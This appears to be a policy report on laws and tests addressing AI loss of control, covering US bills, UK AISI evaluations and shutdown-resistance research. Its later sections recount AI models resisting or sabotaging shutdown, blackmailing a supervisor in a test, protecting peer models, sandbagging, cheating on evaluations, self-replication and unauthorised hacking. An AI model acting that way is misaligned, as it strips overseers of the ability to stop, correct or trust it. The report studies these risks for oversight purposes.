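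Warnings may come sooner from employees than from official reports. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to let them report anonymously inside the company. Its protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team might be the first to see a model improve unexpectedly but would have to rely on the state's more general whistleblower law.

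Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a fair criticism of California's law, and the audits in Illinois partly address it. None of the three states has its own laboratories or officials testing frontier models under these laws.

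### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On the day California enacted SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. It contains the broadest definition of loss of control in any of the American texts. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

- acts contrary to its instructions or programming
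- deviates from the rules set by its designers or operators
- changes operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- behaves unpredictably in some other way that is harmful to humanity

A chatbot that answers in English after a user asks for French would meet the first condition. Only the condition about subverting oversight or shutdown clearly describes a system that people may be unable to stop. Such a loose definition would be a serious problem in a law that punished companies for each event, but it is less harmful here because it mainly guides what the Department of Energy looks for when it tests models. Researchers who want to understand how systems escape control also have good reason to record minor disobedience.

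The senators also define "scheming behavior", which includes an AI system "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". Evidence of such hiding would help officials judge whether a leap in capability is real or only apparent. The government's tests would be classified and, where feasible, include blind evaluations, which might make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

This bill is also the American text closest to TC260's warning about AI that speeds up its own progress. Its definition of superintelligence includes an AI's ability to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could circumvent human control. The department would have to report on how far models can automate AI development and prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization". The bill refers to "rapidly advancing" capabilities but does not describe a sudden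 leap.

The bill would require developers to take part in the testing programme and hand over materials such as code and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without doing so would pay at least $1 million a day. Because release depends only on participation, a developer could still release a model that performed alarmingly in the tests, unless Congress passed another law. The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also be hard to change, because any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress. The bill has not moved beyond the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

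### A government kill switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Moran had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

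The bill defines loss of control as a scenario in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Its examples include changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a shutdown mechanism, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, and disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context". This definition is narrower than the senators', and it needs to be, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down the system after any such "covered incident". The company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and refusal could cost it up to $20 million a day.

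Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. Covered incidents also include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Both thresholds are far lower than those in the state laws. Companies would have to report a system that resisted shutdown even if it harmed nobody, which would close one of the largest gaps in SB 53.

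The bill's main problem is its exception for "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to find a system's flaws in a controlled environment. The July break-in began in a test. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) places news of the break-in in the week the bill was introduced, so the sponsors may have written the exception without this case in mind. They could argue that testing ends when a model leaves the controlled environment, much as the European Commission argues about the exemption in its own law, but it would be safer to say so in the bill.

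The exception also weakens the provision on hidden abilities. Covered incidents include a system's concealment of a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, but the provision would not apply during testing, when a model has the most to gain from hiding its abilities.

The emergency power probably comes too late for a sudden leap, because the Secretary could use it only after an incident, and a rise in ability is not an incident. The bill also asks the Secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, such as slowing a system down or going back to an earlier version. A company with these measures ready could respond to a leap by restricting the new model while it ran more tests, instead of having to choose between full operation and a shutdown.

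The bill could also stop covering some systems as computing prices fall. It covers systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If those prices halved, a system that had cost $120 million to develop would count as a $60 million system and fall outside the definition, although it was no less capable. The Secretary could correct this in the yearly update of the definitions.

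### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an order on cybersecurity, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls it a marked change from his largely hands-off approach, but notes that it rules out any mandatory licensing or approval before release. Companies may give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

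The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, runs the classified tests that accompany the review, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). These tests could reveal that a model is far better at hacking than expected from its training computation. The agency also knows about weaknesses in government systems that are unknown to private testers. But the order provides no general test of whether people can still stop a model, and by 30 days before release, a company may already have been using the model for its own research for several months.

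Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it is voluntary, according to King & Spalding. This seems too harsh. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that participation may become an industry norm, and companies that want government contracts would have reason to take part. Still, a voluntary system is least reliable when a company has made an unexpected advance and fears that a review will delay it, which is also when review matters most.

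### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Its purpose is to gather comments before a formal introduction, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft has rules on safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification. The draft shares much of its vocabulary with the state laws, including "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

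Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan said she joined him because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. An unexpected advance in one model's ability therefore helped produce the draft, although its best-known provisions do not refer to sudden leaps. After the July break-in, Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that "Congress is struggling to keep up" with developers who were moving faster every day.

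On 23 July, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the broader draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to its opening lines, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would establish federal oversight of both the "development and deployment" of frontier AI, so the sponsors want to regulate more than release. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes the bill's independent assessments and mandatory safety frameworks but wants a stronger bill.

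| Federal text | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | In a Senate committee | Would have to take part in government tests before release |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | In effect | May offer models for review up to 30 days before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced in the House, not passed | Would have to be able to stop their systems and obey shutdown orders |
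| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | None; its work on frontier models led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House, not passed | Would have to adopt safety frameworks and accept independent assessment |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

### Developers who ask for limits

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used almost the same phrase for essays in September and on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their own appeals within hours of the second essay. The companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September to police themselves, but Amodei now argued that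 only a law could make everyone comply.

He suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators based inside the companies, and government power to block the training or release of a model. He also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. This is the most direct measure against recursive self-improvement in the American proposals. If AI research by AI cut the time needed to build a new model from four months to two weeks, a 90-day pause would still limit a company to three or four generations a year, and a 60-day pause to about five. Evaluators would also have a known period to test each one.

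The pause would not limit how much one generation improves on the last. A single training run could still produce a leap, and the company could use the new model for other purposes during the pause. The company's evaluators would then matter more, because they could notice the leap before the pause ended.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman reasoned that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals match what people want, might be impossible for humans to control if it were far beyond their understanding. Like the risk tiers in the EU's Code, such limits would need a safety margin to allow for sudden improvement.

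Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen also report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Because the delay costs money, it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but six weeks is a short time to solve a problem he considers a threat to human control.

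Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for governments to test the most advanced models before release and says "it is time to make that testing mandatory". It cites "loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" as evidence that the risks are no longer hypothetical. Companies and independent assessors would also run their own tests, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows.

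Testing before release would not by itself catch a leap during internal use, but Microsoft also wants limits on AI systems that do AI research without meaningful human supervision. These limits would tighten as the systems became more autonomous and capable. Microsoft also proposes that legislatures decide in advance what powers governments will have if some other ability becomes too dangerous to leave to private companies. Officials could begin by asking for information and more tests, and go as far as restricting access to computing power. Deciding in advance suits a sudden leap because a law drafted afterward would probably come too late.

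Microsoft wants high-risk systems to have a safety brake that someone outside the system controls and can use to pause, isolate or terminate it. This is better than the shutdown duty in the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not require companies to keep the switch out of the model's reach. Microsoft also distinguishes mandatory reports of serious incidents from protected sharing of near misses, so companies could exchange early warnings without treating every one as a legal admission.

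### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate protection. This appears to be the first time a government has tried to hold a developer legally liable for such an event.

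A successful suit could change companies' behaviour more than SB 53, because liability for a major incident could far exceed a $1 million fine. It would also put pressure on companies without relying on a list of reportable events, which may omit new kinds of accident. But courts act after the harm, and a case against a large company can take years. Developers may release several generations of models before a court decides whether the safeguards of July 2026 were adequate.

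Foreseeability will be much harder to prove if an accident follows a truly sudden leap in capability. The state would have to show that a developer should have prepared for an ability that it could not have predicted from earlier tests or trends. The documents that SB 53 requires could help the state make this case. A developer that wrote in its own framework that models may become more capable between tests can hardly claim in court that it never considered the possibility.

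### Whether the law should name loss of control

One argument against naming the risk is that it is too speculative to regulate. Nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, so legislators don't know what it looks like as they do with theft. Hochul made a similar complaint about the first version of the RAISE Act, though hers concerned the whole bill. The broad federal definitions support the objection because officials could apply them to almost any malfunction.

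The state laws require large developers to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system, publish their plans and report specific events. They do not ban anything based on a forecast that a system will escape, and their thresholds of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage exclude most malfunctions. California's legislators also found that companies' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. If the laws did not name loss of control as a risk, a company could publish a long safety framework about weapons and hacking and leave it out.

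The objection about cost comes mainly from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain, because large developers can absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot. He added that such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His concern is reasonable for audits and resident evaluators, but it hardly applies to the existing state laws. Under those laws, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it has to publish a safety framework only if it also earns more than $500 million a year. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model for a few thousand dollars would normally have no duties under them.

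Exempting small companies has its own risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and alter. California's legislators accepted that small developers might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need another law.

The most influential objection in Washington is competition with China. In a December 2025 executive order (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), Trump linked American leadership in AI to security and "dominance across many domains". Requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours would hardly affect that lead. A pause of up to 90 days for each generation could, particularly if Chinese developers did not have to pause. The objection is therefore strong against some of what Amodei wants but weak against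 naming loss of control in a reporting law, especially since China has named the risk in its own framework and asked its companies to build stop controls.

Federal preemption, where national law overrides state law, divides even people who want regulation. The draft Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that had already drawn Trahan considerable criticism, according to Roll Call (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) calls the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action but reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

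There is a good case for a single federal law. The federal government has classified tests and intelligence agencies, while a state emergency office would have to rely mostly on what companies tell it. The three states have also prepared for such a law by allowing developers to meet their reporting duties through an equivalent federal rule, though Illinois requires that rule to include equivalent audits.

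The risk is that Congress overrides the states and then falls behind AI development. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years. States that could not amend their laws during that time would depend entirely on Congress to respond, and Congress has not yet passed any of the bills before it. A safer federal law would set minimum duties and let states add to them, or at least let them act again as soon as a model exceeded an agreed capability threshold.

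## Government testing in the United Kingdom and the shared scientific reports

The United Kingdom funds a state institute to measure what the most capable AI models can do, including the abilities a model would need to escape human control. The country has no statute on frontier AI and no official list of duties for developers.

### From Bletchley Park to the AI Security Institute

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed loss of control, misuse and societal harms as risks for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to address. Before the summit, the government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, and British policy has relied on this kind of cooperation since.

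On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories saw substantial risks in deliberate misuse and in the "unintended issues of control" that EU legislators later listed in a recital to the AI Act. They attributed these problems partly to people not fully understanding what AI can do, which makes it hard to predict. The declaration therefore linked control problems to unpredictability almost two years before TC260's sentence on leaps, although an ability that is hard to predict need not arrive suddenly.

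The government launched its AI Safety Institute the same month. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) describes the institute as the first state-sponsored organisation of its kind and its main role as testing models before and after release. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

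Loss of control stayed in the institute's remit after the renaming, although the new name suggests human attackers more than AI systems that disobey. A month later, AISI set out its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control.

### Could a model copy itself?

A model that can copy itself to other machines is much harder to stop than one confined to its developer's computers, so AISI tests for the skills needed to self-replicate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, brings together two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems. The self-replication tests come from a set of 20 called RepliBench, and the published trend uses 11 of them. They cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. In one task, the model has to pass the identity checks that financial services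 require, and in another, it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

The institute normally gives each model ten attempts at each task and averages the results. Its main findings on autonomy and hacking show large gains in about two years.

| Ability | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified steps of self-replication | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
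| Software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% (late 2025) |
| Length of hacking task a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |

The tasks are simplified, and a real escape would require success at several stages in a row without anyone noticing, so a 60% score does not mean that a model could escape in six attempts out of ten. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access.

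Because a model must succeed at every stage to escape, the danger could also grow suddenly. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). At 90% per stage, it would complete all four about 66% of the time, so raising its success rate at each stage by half would make escape about five times as likely. These figures are only illustrative, because real stages are not independent and a model might be able to retry after a failure. But they show how steady progress on individual stages can produce something close to a leap in the chance of completing them all, and why officials should not wait for a model to do so before they worry.

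These tests measure what a model can do when told to. In December 2025, AISI had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate itself spontaneously.

### A doubling time that shortened

AISI's best evidence on the speed of progress comes from a set of hacking tests. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. From these times and a model's results, it calculated the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then fitted an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time.

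In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the older rate and about 5.9 at the newer one. An official who planned a year ahead with the older figure would have prepared for less than half of the ability that the newer trend implied.

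Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. This is one of the clearest official measurements of something like a sudden capability leap, meaning progress much faster than the earlier trend. AISI had published its earlier estimates and could compare the new models with them.

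The measurement has weaknesses. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. The trend also rests on a small number of models, although the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out. For software tasks in general, AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. This suggests the jump may have been larger in hacking than in software work as a whole, but one new model cannot shift a fitted trend much, even if its result is far above the line.

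### Jumps that the tests can miss

Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so a model that could manage 13-hour tasks and one that could manage 130-hour tasks might get the same score. AISI could therefore see that the new models had beaten the trend but could not say reliably by how much. Any test with a maximum score becomes least informative just after a large leap in capability. AISI is developing harder tests, which will also have a maximum score.

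The institute also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This limit makes old and new models comparable, but it means the tests don't measure what a model can do with more computation. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated company networks, and found that performance there would probably keep improving with more.

One of these simulations is a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones". A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI, which had already tested an earlier version, concluded that notable jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases". A rule that requires tests only when a company launches a new model would miss a jump of this kind.

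A model's capabilities also depend on the software around it. In an experiment that AISI described in December 2025, its staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave to a leading model, without retraining it. The model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best set-up reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed.

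A model might also hide its ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no case of a model reasoning about underperforming without being told to, though a few models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. The finding is reassuring but limited, because the search relied largely on what models wrote about their reasoning and could have missed a model that didn't write down its intention.

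AISI's detection methods also worked less well on a larger model doing a complex task. One likely reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and these are difficult to distinguish from deliberate ones. A hidden ability would also be most dangerous on hard tasks.

By July 2026, AISI had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging makes it look less capable, so evaluators may need to read the full record carefully to explain a sudden change in a score. The tests can also go wrong. In 2026, agents in one of AISI's hacking evaluations took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

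### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also supported a shared scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and AISI coordinated the interim edition in May 2024. Much like the UN's climate panel, the report reviews the evidence without recommending particular laws.

The 2026 edition, published in February, counts a case as loss of control only if people have no clear path to regaining control. The experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They did not settle on how probable it is in the future, because specialists disagree too much. Some think it is implausible, some think it is likely, and others think it is fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

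Much of the disagreement concerns three conditions for loss of control. An AI system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to the outside world to succeed. AISI's tests give good evidence on the first, at least for single skills, but much less on the other two. Someone can accept all of AISI's scores and still think loss of control is unlikely, for example because they expect developers to notice and correct a dangerous tendency.

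The experts noted that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. They thought progress to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. This supports TC260's cautious claim that a leap "cannot be excluded", but it gives planners no reason to treat a leap as the expected case.

The February assessment predates both Mythos Preview and the July break-in at Hugging Face. Both events make the experts' qualification about improving abilities more important, but neither refutes the judgement on current systems, because strong hacking ability and a temporary escape fall short of a permanent loss of control.

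The same assessment describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or useless, while those that wait for clear evidence may act too late. A sudden leap would make the dilemma worse by shortening the time between clear evidence and harm. A government could spend the first year watching an ability that took three years to become dangerous, but if the ability took only three weeks, the government would need its measures ready before the evidence appeared.

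### What the Singapore Consensus proposes

Researchers who want better evidence have agreed on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out priorities from a conference in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. The more than 100 participants came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI and the EU's AI Office.

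Chinese participation was substantial. Four of the 14 steering committee members work at Tsinghua University or research institutes in Shanghai. The other contributors included staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and two people from CAICT, the state think tank that had given loss of control a medium-to-low priority six months earlier. They all took part as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers. Nobody from the US government or the Cyberspace Administration of China is listed.

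This mix is unusual. The main network of government testing institutes has ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China, according to AISI (2026). It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". The network finished its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026.

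Casper and Mindermann use the same strict definition of loss of control as the International AI Safety Report. They include people passively giving up control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. For assessing the risk, they propose measuring both what a system could do to undermine control and how often and why it does so. The relevant abilities include evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, hacking, and doing AI research. Their wider priorities for the problem include:

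- tests that still work when a model recognises them
- clear red lines for abilities and tendencies that undermine control
- checks on the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI systems
- measures of how far developers have automated AI research
- secure ways for outside authorities to learn when a model in internal use crosses a regulatory threshold

The last two would help most if a sudden leap began inside a developer's laboratory, because release dates and public test scores would show it only later.

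Casper and Mindermann call the assessment of loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", and regard existing results on self-replication and resistance to shutdown as early evidence about its components. They add that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst a model might do. A bad test result proves that a problem exists, so it deserves more confidence than a good one, which may only mean that the testers missed the problem.

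Some of the scenarios they want researchers to study don't require a sudden leap in capability or an AI that rebels. For example, people could deliberately release agents that act on their own and earn money to pay for their computing power. Casper and Mindermann report that scientists now have credible fears of AI systems becoming "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". Even merely competent agents might fit that description if thousands of copies were running and nobody was responsible for them.

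In their clearest example of a sudden change, new models increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Even if the models' underlying ability had grown smoothly, the people who had to repair the software would have experienced a leap.

### Tests without the power to stop

If AISI found that a new model could copy itself to outside servers in nine of ten attempts, it could warn the developer and ministers, and share the result with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. But it could not forbid the developer to release the model or keep using it internally. AISI might not even see the model, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

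In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government had not introduced such a law, according to Rough. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make rules on AI safety, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used these powers by October. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by AISI, states that AISI "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", but also warns that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk.

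There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. A company may show more to a technical partner than to an official who can fine it, and AISI has tested many models before release. Britain also has limited leverage, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. A British ban would not stop a company from training a model in California or using it there. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider AISI highly effective so far and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

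But this cooperation, like the voluntary reviews under the American executive order, is least reliable just after an unexpected advance. A company may also disagree with AISI about the danger. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, objects that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, the disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ.

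The committee identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of defined risk thresholds, legal access to models, mandatory incident reports, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. It also found too little control over models that companies train and use internally. It wants legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention on AI safety. It has called for evidence on how Britain could secure the convention in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. Unlike a British law, a convention could bind developers in other countries if their governments joined.

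The defined thresholds may matter as much as the power to stop. Casper and Mindermann note that some AI companies have revised their safety frameworks after crossing their own risk thresholds. If Parliament gave AISI access to every model but let companies set the thresholds, a company could respond to a capability leap by raising its threshold instead of pausing.

The speed of testing would also limit the use of legal powers. AISI's *Technical primer*, from 30 November 2026, warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards. AISI needs time to build a harder test, run it and check the records for cheating. If a developer produced a new generation of models every month and each test took two months, officials would be deciding about a model that the developer had already replaced twice.

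## The tests and incidents that regulators cite

In its 2026 framework, TC260 cited unnamed "industry reports" of models that disabled a shutdown script, models that performed worse or disguised their actions when they detected that they were being tested, and models that broke into outside systems to raise their scores. Readers can only infer the sources of these claims from the details.

### Models that kept working after a shutdown order

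The first claim, about a shutdown script, refers to an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a US group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) calls it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. The researchers had thirteen leading models request and answer maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would run a script to switch it off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

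These rates are less alarming because the instructions conflicted. The researchers had told the models to finish a task and gave them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt made clear that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task, and fell to 2% only when the prompt ranked shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

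Google DeepMind's interpretability team then ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions stated that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, the model complied in all 1,000 trials, even when told that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 trials each. As a control, the team removed the conflict by ordering the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models obeyed every time. In the original version, Gemini's written reasoning often included the idea that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

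This is good evidence against a survival instinct, at least in these models. Thorstad also argues that the Palisade study covers one harmless task and that most of the resistance to shutdown came from a single model, Grok 4. The second point holds only for the runs with an explicit instruction to comply. In the runs without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

The explanation is also less reassuring about control than about motives, because a model that disables its shutdown switch just to finish a maths quiz still can't be stopped with that switch. Operators can write instructions that put shutdown above everything else, but they have to remember to do so for every agent, and nobody can foresee every other way a task might conflict with people's wishes.

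In a more famous but more artificial test, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails, from which the model could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had supplied both the threat of shutdown and the means of blackmail, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in an ordinary office, but it does show that training had not ruled out the behaviour.

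Prompts can also make sabotage more likely by stressing how much a goal matters. Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves without such language, and that businesses rarely use it. But a team from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz left such language out of its tests and still found models protecting other models from shutdown. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model it had a history of friendly exchanges with.

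Conflicting instructions explain this result less well. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", and that the models may simply be reproducing patterns of human loyalty from their training data. Neither explanation requires a wish for power, but under either one the behavior could cause trouble for developers who use one AI system to supervise another.

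### A more realistic shutdown test

After TC260 published its framework, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tried to make shutdown tests more like ordinary work. In each test, they stopped a recording of an AI agent doing a programming task at one of ten points, inserted one of six shutdown messages and recorded the tested model's next response. They used 50 recordings from each of three sources: two standard sets of programming tasks and a collection of real developers' sessions with an AI. With seven models, this came to 63,000 tests.

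Models could also check a digital signature to confirm that the order to stop came from the operator. A careful agent should ignore such an order from a stranger, so without this check, a researcher can't tell whether a model that ignores the order is being cautious or disobedient.

The models failed to stop in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on the two standard sets and in 1.4% of tests on real sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench, one of the standard sets. Doubt about who sent the order doesn't explain all the failures, since about 61% of those in the real sessions came after the model had confirmed the signature. In one test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair.

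For comparison, Biyani and colleagues sent the same six messages without any way to check them, collecting 300 responses per model on each standard set. They also hid a shutdown message in files or data that each model read during 32 tasks. A good agent should ignore such a message because anyone could have put it there.

| Model | Failed to stop, order could be checked | Failed to stop, order could not be checked | Stopped for a planted message |
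|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

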